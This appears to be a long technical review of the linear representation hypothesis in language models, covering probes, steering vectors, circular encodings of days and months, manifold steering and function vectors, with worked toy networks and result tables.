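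A linear regression can also predict dates well when the model arranges them along a curve. Suppose a model places the years of a century in order, evenly spaced, along a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The dot product with the vector (−1, 1) then rises almost linearly from −1 in the first year to 1 in the last, so a linear regression would fit the years closely. Engels and colleagues found a curved arrangement of the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small.

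Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, show the same thing in an experiment where the true values are known. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly match that distribution, so its activations must carry an estimate of the mean and the spread. Although the activations trace out a curve as the true mean goes from 300 to 700, linear probes told nine different means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at layer 15.

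The way the probes transfer shows that the representation is curved. A probe that separates a mean of 300 from one of 350 also works for nearby pairs, but it gets worse for pairs further along the curve. If a single straight direction represented "larger mean", the probe would keep working.

### Truthfulness, sentiment and political stance

Researchers have also looked for values in the sense of dispositions, such as a model's tendency to answer honestly. These are properties of the model, whereas whether a statement is true or a film review is positive is a fact about a text, and hence data. A probe on true and false statements gives evidence about how the model represents such data. Steering is needed to show that a direction also affects how the model behaves.

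The usual steering vector is an average difference. For a set of questions $x$, each with an answer $y_+$ that shows the trait and an answer $y_-$ that does not, one computes

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)} \big[a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\big]$$

where $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of questions. Adding a multiple of $v$ should then strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it.

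Some early evidence came from sentiment. Lee and colleagues list a 2023 study by Turner and colleagues that steered the output of four models, including GPT-2 XL, from negative to positive, and a 2024 study of film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In both studies, probing and steering worked best in the middle layers. Early work also found directions for truth, though Bartoszcze and colleagues note that some of the probes generalised poorly.

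Studies from 2025 extended this to more traits and somewhat newer models. Nguyen and Leng found directions for truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues could read and shift a liberal or conservative perspective in three 7-billion-parameter models. Agarwal and colleagues covered six traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and pessimism, in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 13B. Chen and colleagues named such directions persona vectors. They computed a vector for each of several traits, such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, by comparing average activations on responses with and without the trait, and used the vector to monitor and steer the trait.

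Because steering changes behaviour in these studies, they are evidence of causal use. But an average effect can hide a great deal.

### Steering that goes the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs instead of averages. They computed steering vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the trait. The question's steerability is the slope of that preference as the strength increases. A negative slope means that the vector reduces the preference it was meant to increase.

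Steerability varied widely in every dataset, and in several of them almost half the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from a superficial feature, the letter that labelled the answer. In some datasets the vector worked much better when the desired answer was labelled "B" than when it was labelled "A", and in others the reverse. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors, so the vector was not simply a direction for the letter. Vectors that worked under one kind of prompt usually also worked under another, but less well on average.

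Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for traits that are hard to steer. The datasets may have been too small or too poor, the model may not represent the trait linearly, or the model may represent what we call one trait as several separate things. Only the second explanation counts directly against the hypothesis, though the third would mean that the feature we named is not one the model uses.

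*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives some indication of when steering fails. It compares the activation difference for each pair of answers with the average difference. Steering works better when the individual differences point roughly the same way as the average, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer form clearly separate clusters. One would expect this if some traits have a direction and others do not, because averaging differences that point in many directions still produces a vector, but that vector need not represent anything.

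*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) points to a different cause of unreliable steering. It measures how abruptly a model's behaviour changes as the steering vector moves slightly in each direction. In a few directions, called sharp, tiny movements cause large and erratic changes. These directions account for only 1–5% of the squared length of a typical steering vector, but steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour in 53–100% of cases, depending on the condition. On this account, a trait may well have a usable direction, and steering fails because the vector also includes a small component along sharp directions, to which later layers respond nonlinearly. Unreliable steering is therefore weak evidence against linear representation, but it does undermine the inference that a model has a direction for a trait because we can compute a steering vector for it.

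### Circles for days and months

The best-known evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a single direction, comes from how language models represent the days of the week. Engels and colleagues searched for counterexamples by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and examining the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small, one group represents the days in order around a circle, another does the same for the months, and a third represents the years of the 20th century along a similar curve. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

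A two-dimensional pattern refutes the strong form only if it can't be split into separate one-dimensional features. Latitude and longitude fill a plane, but they vary independently, so they are two features with a direction each. Features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog, can also be split into separate directions. A circle of radius 1 can't be split in either way, because its coordinates depend on each other (if the horizontal one is 1, the vertical one must be 0) and both are usually nonzero at once.

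A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 such questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing, so it seems unable to use them for this task.

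The intervention works on the activation at the word "Monday":

1. Fit a linear probe that maps the activation, reduced to its five main dimensions, to the day's ideal place on a circle.
2. Replace the whole activation with the average over all prompts, which removes the information about which day it is.
3. Write in the position of another day, such as Friday, in the plane of the circle only.

If the model uses the circle to represent the day, it should now lean towards "Sunday", two days after Friday. In the early layers of both models, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a real prompt about Friday. The effect disappeared after the layers at which the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. In tests that also used points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. This is strong evidence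 that the models use the circle to produce their answers. It is better than most of the evidence for single directions because the intervention removes other information at that word.

Treating the circle as seven ordinary features, with one direction for each day, describes where the days are but leaves out their order, which the model's representations seem to preserve. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies further towards Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does.

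A single vector also cannot represent "one day later". If the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, neighbouring days are about 51° apart and the step from Monday to Tuesday is roughly (−0.38, 0.78). Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), and adding the same step gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is at an angle of 165°. The nearest day is Thursday, at 154°, so the step moves Friday back a day instead of forward to Saturday.

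### What is left of the strong form

Engels and colleagues accept that a circle still lies in a linear subspace. They call their features linear in that sense, and nonlinear only because they need more than one dimension. Their probe for the circle is also linear. They propose that an activation is still a sum of many features, but that each feature can occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction.

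However, this changes the claim by giving up the idea that a feature has one direction and a strength, which ordinary steering and most probes rely on. The remaining claim is that features occupy small subspaces that a linear probe can find. It is also unclear how many features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable circles and say they do not know whether the cause is their method or a real scarcity. Other researchers have also reported curved arrangements, such as a spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA-3 70B and helices for numbers. Bartoszcze and colleagues conclude that the weak form has much stronger support than the strong one.

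The reply about subspaces does not answer one counterexample. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues studied GRUs, a type of recurrent network, that had to repeat a sequence of tokens. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one vector, including the order of the tokens. Some of the GRUs encoded each token's position in the length of its vector. The length might be 1 if the token came first, 0.1 if it came second, and 0.01 if it came third, so that the positions form concentric layers like those of an onion. A token's vector has the same direction at every position, so position has no subspace of its own.

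This refutes even the weakened version of the strong form for neural networks in general, but it is less informative about language models, because a transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each token and so has less need to compress a sequence into one vector. GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix, which fits into a few dimensions.

### Steering along curves

If features lie on curves, steering in a straight line should take a model through activations that it never produces on its own. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each possible answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Such a curve, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, is called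 a manifold. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. To steer from Monday to Friday, they replaced the activation with a series of points along the first curve or the straight line between the points for the two days.

Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Steering along the line made it jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle the model sometimes put more probability on unrelated words than on any day. The table gives two comparisons from the paper. The correlations measure how well distances between activations match distances along the curve of outputs, and the departures measure how far steered outputs stray from that curve, with lower values being more natural.

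| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from natural outputs. Without using the fitted curve of activations, they searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, though the match was only moderate when the concept was age. This makes it less likely that the curve is an artefact of the fitting.

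However, the two kinds of steering start and end at the same activations and differ only in between. The straight line therefore works just as well if the only goal is to turn Monday into Friday. The curve matters for intermediate values and for using one vector from several starting points. All four tasks also have an order that the researchers knew beforehand.

Sarfati and colleagues found a similar problem with the lists of random numbers. Moving activations halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 should make the model predict numbers around 500 with the same spread as before. Straight-line steering shifted the mean but made the spread much larger, while steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the original. The probes in this experiment were almost perfect, so a feature can be linearly readable and still have no single direction that changes it cleanly.

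Dispositions usually have no known order like that of the days, which makes a curve harder to find. *Curveball Steering* (2026) fits one with polynomial kernel PCA, which looks for the main curved patterns in a set of activations, and reports better results than linear steering across several models and concepts. If traits such as sycophancy also lie on curves, that might explain some of the inputs that Tan and colleagues saw move the wrong way. But a more flexible method can do better for other reasons, and better steering is much less direct evidence of a curve than the experiments on days and months.

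## What the hypothesis would have to claim about operations

The circle of days describes where a model places Monday and Tuesday, but not the operation that gets it from one to the other when a prompt asks for the next day. The claim that a model represents this operation linearly could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

### Four meanings

Let $e(w)$ be the vector for a word $w$, and let $f$ be an operation such as antonym, so that $f(\text{hot})$ is "cold".

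- Tag: the activation contains a vector $v_f$, the same for every word, which indicates that $f$ is due. Later layers receive $e(w) + v_f$ and work out the answer.
- Displacement: one fixed vector carries every input to its output, so $e(f(w)) = e(w) + v_f$.
- Matrix: multiplying by one matrix carries every input to its output, so $e(f(w)) = M_f\, e(w)$, perhaps with a constant vector added.
- Weights only: the network turns $w$ into $f(w)$, but nothing in its activations stands for $f$.

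Tags and displacements are easy to confuse because researchers test both by adding a vector to an activation. Adding a displacement produces the answer, while adding an operation tag only selects the operation and leaves the rest of the network to carry it out. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its vectors in the second way, as triggers, and compares them to the references a computer program uses to name one of its own functions and call it later. A reference is useless if the program doesn't contain the function, and a tag would likewise do nothing if the weights couldn't perform the operation. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* counts a function definition in a programming language as a standard case of explicit representation. Such a definition contains the steps of the operation, whereas a tag only has to differ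 from other tags.

A model can handle many tasks without any tag. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, define such a model by what goes in and what comes out. It takes an input from $\mathcal{X}$ and a task from $\mathcal{T}$, and returns probabilities over the possible answers $\mathcal{Y}$:

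$$P : \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{T} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y})$$

They define a task as the probabilities of the answers for each input. By this definition, an instruction to give the opposite and a list of antonym pairs represent the same task. The tag meaning adds the claim that the network converts both into the same direction, which the definition does not require. One of their examples is a model trained on medical records that receives only a patient's history. To estimate the risk of a heart attack, for example, users have the model simulate many possible futures and count how often one occurs. The model never receives the question, so its activations need not represent the question.

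### Hot and cold

The coordinate $x$ is again +1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold". Multiplying it by −1, a matrix with a single entry, gives the antonym of either word, but no single displacement works for both.

A tag needs a second coordinate. Let $t$ be 0 if the network should repeat the word and 1 if it should give the antonym. Two neurons are then enough to produce the right answer $y$:

$$y = 2\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + t - 1)\big] - 1$$

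ReLU again sets negative numbers to zero.

| Word and operation | $x$ | $t$ | First neuron | Second neuron | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat "hot" | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | hot |
| Repeat "cold" | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | cold |
| Antonym of "hot" | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | cold |
| Antonym of "cold" | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | hot |

The tag is represented linearly. A probe can read $t$ off the activation $(x, t)$, and adding the vector (0, 1) switches the network from repeating to giving antonyms, whichever word it has. But the network cannot execute the operation linearly. Suppose $y = ax + bt + c$. Repeating the two words correctly requires $a = 1$ and $c = 0$. The antonym of "hot" then requires $b = -2$, but the antonym of "cold" requires $b = +2$. The correct output is $x(1 - 2t)$, which contains a product of the word and the tag, much as the colour of an Othello piece was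 a product of two simpler features.

The tag also works only at the right strength. If a researcher adds half of it ($t = 0.5$), the network outputs 0 for both words. At $t = 2$ the network still turns "hot" into −1, but it turns "cold" into 3. So an experiment that adds a genuine tag at the wrong strength could fail.

A researcher who looked only at antonym prompts, where $t = 1$, would find that the output is always −1 times the input and might conclude that the network applies a matrix. The matrix and the tag are compatible, because the tag selects the operation and the matrix describes its effect on the two words. But the matrix only summarizes what the neurons do to these words. For a lukewarm word at $x = 0$, multiplying by the matrix gives 0, while the network outputs −1.

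### The same behaviour without a tag

In a real prompt the model has to infer the operation from examples. Suppose that a network receives one example pair with the values $a$ and $b$, followed by a new word $x$, all of them +1 or −1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the network should repeat $x$, and otherwise it should give the antonym. Four neurons can do this directly:

$$y = 2\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b-x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b+x-2)\big] - 1$$

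Each neuron activates for exactly one three-word combination whose answer is "hot". For the other four combinations, no neuron activates and the answer is "cold".

This network is right on all eight prompts, and nothing in it stands for "antonym". All four neurons are zero both when it repeats "cold" and when it gives the antonym of "hot", so no probe on them, linear or not, could reliably identify the operation. A linear probe on $a$, $b$ and $x$ fails too, because the operation depends on whether $a$ and $b$ are equal, which is again determined by their product. The activations contain the information that determines the operation only as data about the three words, which makes this network a clear example of the weights-only meaning.

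The scheme needs many more neurons as the vocabulary grows. With 1,000 words that have an antonym, there are about a million combinations of an example pair and a new word. A network that first reduced the example pair to a tag could use roughly a thousand neurons to recognise the pairs and another thousand to produce the answers. This difference is a reason to expect tags in models that perform many operations, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

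### Antonyms, capital letters and rotations

The failure of displacements does not depend on placing "hot" and "cold" at +1 and −1. Todd and colleagues give a general argument. If adding $v$ turns each word of an antonym pair into the other, then

$$e(\text{hot}) + v = e(\text{cold}) \quad\text{and}\quad e(\text{cold}) + v = e(\text{hot})$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so the two words would have the same vector. The same reasoning applies to any operation that returns to its starting point when repeated. Applying "the next day" seven times leads from Monday back to Monday, so $7v = 0$. Since a single function vector can trigger antonyms in both directions, Todd and colleagues conclude that it is not a displacement between word vectors.

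Even with different vectors for a word as input and as output, a transformer could not use one fixed displacement to repeat words and another to produce antonyms. The antonym displacement could work alone if the output vectors were a mirror image of the input vectors, but the same model can also repeat words. If one displacement carried "hot" and "cold" to their own output vectors, and another carried each to the output vector of the other, the difference between the two output vectors would have to equal its own negative, so the output vectors would be identical.

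Matrices can express more than displacements can, as researchers found when they built vector models of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. A method called TransE represents each relation as a displacement. *RotatE* (2019) uses a rotation instead, to cover relations that are symmetric, inverses of each other, or composed of two others. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) explains that a rotation is symmetric if it turns each coordinate, a complex number, by 0° or 180°. The antonym relation, for example, would be a turn of 180°. Reversing a relation's rotation gives its inverse, and adding the angles of two relations gives their composition.

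Rotations have limits too. *Rot-Pro* (2021) points out that they cannot represent transitive relations, and adds projections to handle them. A related problem arises with writing a word in capital letters. Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, so its matrix must satisfy $M^2 = M$. Every rotation has an inverse, and multiplying both sides by $M^{-1}$ gives $M = I$, the matrix that changes nothing. A projection can satisfy the equation while discarding information, which suits this operation because "Paris" and "paris" both become "PARIS" and the original cannot be recovered from the result. These knowledge-graph methods choose the form of each relation in advance and train vectors to fit it, so they show what each form can express but not which form a language model uses.

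The four meanings also differ in what it takes to combine or undo operations:

| Meaning | Can it cover antonym? | One operation, then another | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Yes, if the weights can perform it | No fixed rule for the vectors | Subtracting the tag cancels the request |
| Displacement | No | Add the two vectors | Subtract the vector |
| Matrix | Yes | Multiply the matrices in order | Use the inverse matrix, if there is one |
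| Weights only | Yes | Run one computation after the other | Needs weights for the inverse operation |

### Which version of the hypothesis covers which meaning

The original formulation covers only features of the input, so it can apply to tags but not to the operations themselves. Under the weak form, each tag researchers find is another example of a feature with a direction, but this form doesn't predict how many operations have tags. The additive form treats an activation as a sum of feature vectors, so it predicts that the tag for antonym is the same vector whether the word is "hot" or "big".

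The strong form, which covers every feature a network uses, requires a tag for every operation only if the network uses "which operation is due" as a variable. The network without a tag uses no such variable, so it does not refute the strong form, even though no direction in it stands for "antonym". In a comment below *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the essay's author reads the hypothesis more broadly, as implying that every mechanism can be usefully explained through directions. Another commenter replies that MLPs are an obvious counterexample. The hot and cold example shows why one might think so, since the neurons' inputs and outputs are ordinary directions but the step between them is not linear.

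Among the claims that Park and colleagues distinguish, the subspace claim comes closest to a displacement, though it requires only that the differences between paired words point in the same direction, not that they have the same length. It cannot cover antonym, because (hot, cold) and (cold, hot) are both examples of the operation and their differences point in opposite directions, so they cannot both be positive multiples of one vector. A concept such as English⇒French avoids this problem because its pairs always go from English to French. The measurement and intervention claims fit tags better. A probe would detect which operation is to be applied, and adding a vector would change the operation without changing the word.

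The definition that Lee and colleagues propose supports the matrix meaning. In their condition for representation formation, the target of the probe can be a number or label, but it can also be the vector of another word. Country to capital would then count as linearly represented if some affine map took a model's activation for "France" close to its vector for "Paris", and likewise for other countries. However, the researcher fits this map, and it is not part of the activation. A good fit shows that the capital can be read from the country's activation, which is a fact about data, but it does not show whether the model uses such a map to find the capital.

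No version supports the weights-only meaning, because all of them are claims about activations.

### Tests for an operation vector

Extending the hypothesis to operations requires ruling out simpler explanations of why a vector appears to represent an operation. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) arranges the possible evidence as a ladder: the model performs the task, a probe can decode the operation, an intervention changes the answer, and the effect transfers to another domain. No step guarantees the next, as the small networks above illustrate.

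A probe should be able to identify the operation when the answer is held fixed. If every antonym prompt in a dataset has the answer "cold" and every repetition prompt has the answer "hot", a probe for the operation may be detecting only the answer. It is better to compare repeating "hot" with giving the antonym of "cold", since both answers are "hot". Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, build this control into a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence says that a company hired new engineers, "The company did not hire new engineers" contradicts it through negation, and "The company fired new engineers" contradicts it through an antonym. The dataset has six such changes, three for each of two answer labels. A classifier using only the label would identify the right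 change a third of the time, whereas theirs was right in 85–99% of cases, depending on the model. It could still have used cues in the wording, such as "not". The changes were also already in the text, so the result shows that activations reflect the operation behind a sentence, not that the model was about to perform it.

The vector should also cause the operation on inputs that were not used to construct it. Decoding cannot establish this. If we gave the hot and cold network a third coordinate that copied $t$ but fed into no neuron, a probe could read the operation from it perfectly, but changing it would have no effect. New inputs are needed because a vector may carry particular answers. Adding −2 to $x$, for instance, looks like the antonym operation if tested only on "hot". Even if the vector works on new inputs, it may just favour a whole class of words. A vector that raised the scores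 of all capital cities might lead the model to answer "Paris" after "France" simply because the two are associated. Testing pairs of operations with the same possible answers, such as the next and the previous number, is more informative.

Success on new words may still depend on the form of the prompt, so the effect should persist when the wording changes and, for a general operation, when the domain changes. In the network without a tag, suppose the example pair is "hot" and "hot". Subtracting 2 from $b$ makes the network give the antonym of any new word, so the vector passes the previous test. The pair "cold" and "cold" calls for the same operation, but with that pair, subtracting 2 from $b$ produces an answer on the "hot" side for both words. This shows that the vector changed one example and did not represent the operation.

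Shan tests whether operations carry over between domains in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the integers from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p. The experiment takes the difference between the activations for "previous" and "next" at the number 3, and adds it while the model is working out the letter after i. The model should then favour h over j. Copying the answer for 3 would not help, since i corresponds to 8. Only one of 36 planned combinations passed in both rounds, though many of the others failed earlier because the model did not perform the tasks reliably enough. The difference was also computed separately for each input, so this success does not show that one vector works for all of them. The previous item is always two places behind the next one, so adding the difference might only shift the answer along an ordering that numbers and letters share. Success with another planned operation,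 the reflection of $x$ to $15 - x$, would rule this out, because reflection is its own inverse, like antonym, and no fixed displacement can perform it.

An operation vector must also do better than other vectors. Random vectors of the same length show whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer, but they are a weak control because a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses. A vector for the wrong operation is a stronger control. If a vector only makes the model more likely to answer with a related word, it may well produce the capital after the name of a country, but so would a vector taken from another task. Shan uses both controls and also runs interventions that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, to check that the procedure does not alter the output.

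Testing whether operations can be combined and inverted checks for structure, because a vector can pass all the other tests and still be an arbitrary label, unrelated to the labels of other operations. The tag in the hot and cold example is such a label. Taking the antonym twice should return the original word, and multiplying by −1 twice does this. But adding the tag twice gives $t = 2$, which turns "hot" into −1 and "cold" into 3. Adding vectors also loses the order of operations. Doubling a number and then adding one gives $2x + 1$, while adding one and then doubling gives $2x + 2$, but the sum of the two vectors is the same either way. Matrices keep this difference because their product depends on the order.

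Inversion is similarly ambiguous. If the vector for country to capital is a displacement, subtracting it from "Paris" should give "France". If it is a tag, subtracting it from a prompt that asks for a capital should only remove the request, and the inverse operation needs its own tag. So a failure to combine or invert is evidence against a displacement or a matrix, but a tag could fail both tests and still select the right operation every time.

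## The view that operations are directions

The simplest way to extend the linear representation hypothesis to operations is to treat "the next word should be an opposite" as one more feature with its own direction. A model would store the operation much as it stores the fact that a text is in French, and its weights would then produce the opposite. The best evidence for this view comes from two groups working independently in 2023. Each took a vector from prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, inserted it into a prompt without examples, and found that the model usually performed the task.

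### How to find a function vector

Todd and colleagues first tried a crude version of the experiment on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that contained antonym pairs followed by a new word, and averaged its activations at the last token and layer 12. They then gave it other words without any examples and added the average to its activations at the same layer. GPT-J answered with the word's antonym 24.3% of the time.

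An average activation also contains much that has nothing to do with antonyms, such as the fact that the text is a list of questions and answers. To isolate the task, Todd and colleagues looked at individual attention heads, because only heads can bring information about the examples to the last token. Let $a_{\ell j}(p)$ be the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. For each task $t$, they averaged this output over a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten examples each:

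$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The words change from prompt to prompt but the task stays the same, so averaging across prompts should preserve what relates to the task and weaken the rest.

The next step is to find out which heads matter. Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in each prompt, so that "tall" might be followed by "dry" and "wet" by "short". From such examples the model can hardly tell that "big" calls for "small". They ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ increased:

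$$\text{effect} = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. A head that carries "antonym" should undo some of the damage from the shuffling, while a head that carries only punctuation should make no difference. They averaged the effect of each head over many tasks and kept the strongest heads, which were 10 of the 448 in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of this set of heads, $\mathcal{A}$:

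$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

All tasks use the same heads, so the vectors for "antonym" and "plural" differ only in what those heads output. To test a vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

Even the strongest single head in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 5 percentage points on average. The selected heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "short" and "dry", so the vector may represent the answers and not the operation.

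### Accuracy on new prompts

The main tests cover six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English to French, changing present tense to past, and changing singular to plural. The table gives the average accuracy with and without the vector.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
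| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only words for which the model gives the right answer after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. Todd and colleagues found similar results in GPT-J without this restriction. Selecting the heads was important. Adding the average of the entire activation to GPT-J instead gave an accuracy of only 9.5% without examples.

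On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B without examples. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment, a person's sport and lower-case first letters had little effect.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J rarely completes *The word "x", means* with an antonym, but it did so 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector. Even after "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J with the vector gave an antonym in 52.7% of cases, such as "heal" for "injure". Changing the layout of the question and answer had more varied effects, so the vectors depend partly on the prompt's format.

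The French vector sometimes did more than translate the word. For example, GPT-J translated "link" as "lien" and then continued the sentence in French. This suggests that part of the vector may be a feature that represents "this text is in French", which is data, rather than an instruction to translate.

### Whether the vector only lists likely answers

A function vector might still only make a class of words more likely, such as the names of capital cities. To test this, Todd and colleagues passed each vector directly through the model's final step, which turns an activation into word probabilities. The country-to-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plural vector gave "cards" and "stocks". The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the French vector gave nonsense.

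They then built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words by the same amounts and compared them with the originals on prompts without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Substitute matching 100 words | Substitute matching all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
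| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A list of 100 likely answers does not reproduce the effect for most tasks. The exception is country to capital, where the list recovered more than two thirds of the accuracy. The last column is hard to interpret. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a substitute that matched every probability exactly would have to be almost the same as the original vector, apart from its length. The substitute's accuracy may therefore depend mostly on how closely it matched those probabilities.

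Checking which answers the vector promotes for a particular question is more informative. When the country was South Africa, the vector made "Pret", the first part of "Pretoria", about 110 times as probable, but "London" less than four times as probable. It also favoured "Damascus" over "London" for Syria. A vector that promoted capitals in general would not favour the capital of the country in question. However, the first parts of "Johannesburg" and "Durban" rose almost as much as "Pret", so the vector may specify "a city in this country" as much as "the capital".

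The best control for whether a vector only encodes a list of likely answers is to compare two operations that share the same possible answers. Todd and colleagues made one vector for the next item in a sequence and one for the previous item, using examples with days, months, letters and numbers. In sample outputs from GPT-J, the first vector turned "Sunday" into "Monday", "December" into "January" and "z" into "a". The second turned them into "Saturday", "November" and "y". Without a vector, GPT-J repeated the word. A list of likely answers could not produce both sets of results. The cycles also rule out a fixed displacement from each word to the next, because repeating the same displacement would never lead back to the first word.

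The layers where function vectors work are also evidence against treating them as displacements. Adding a function vector has the largest effect in the early and middle layers, and almost none in roughly the last third of the model. The residual stream carries additions forward, so a vector that led straight to the answer should work in late layers too. The drop suggests that later layers have to carry out the operation, as they would if the vector were an operation tag.

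### Adding function vectors together

Operation tags could be arbitrary labels, or they could have parts that combine. Suppose the prompt contains the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item ("Italy"), another to copy the last ("France"), and a third to give the capital of the first ("Rome"). If "first", "last" and "capital" each contribute their own vector, these three tasks determine the vector for a fourth, the capital of the last item ("Paris"):

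$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

This is the king–queen analogy with tasks instead of words. The table compares using the sum to perform the fourth task with putting ten examples of that task in the prompt, and with using a function vector that Todd and colleagues extracted directly from the task.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J: examples | GPT-J: own vector | GPT-J: sum | Llama 2 70B: examples | Llama 2 70B: own vector | Llama 2 70B: sum |
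|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In Llama 2 70B, the sum did at least as well as the task's own vector on all eight tasks. In Llama 2 13B, it did worse on some tasks, scoring 37% on capitals compared with 73% for the task's own vector. So function vectors have some of the additive structure that the hypothesis attributes to ordinary features, which arbitrary labels would lack.

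But the experiment combines selecting a word with transforming it. It does not combine two transformations, whose sum would be the same whichever came first.

### Task vectors from a whole hidden state

The second group, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, divide in-context learning into two stages. The model first compresses the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and then uses this vector to answer the query $x$:

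$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

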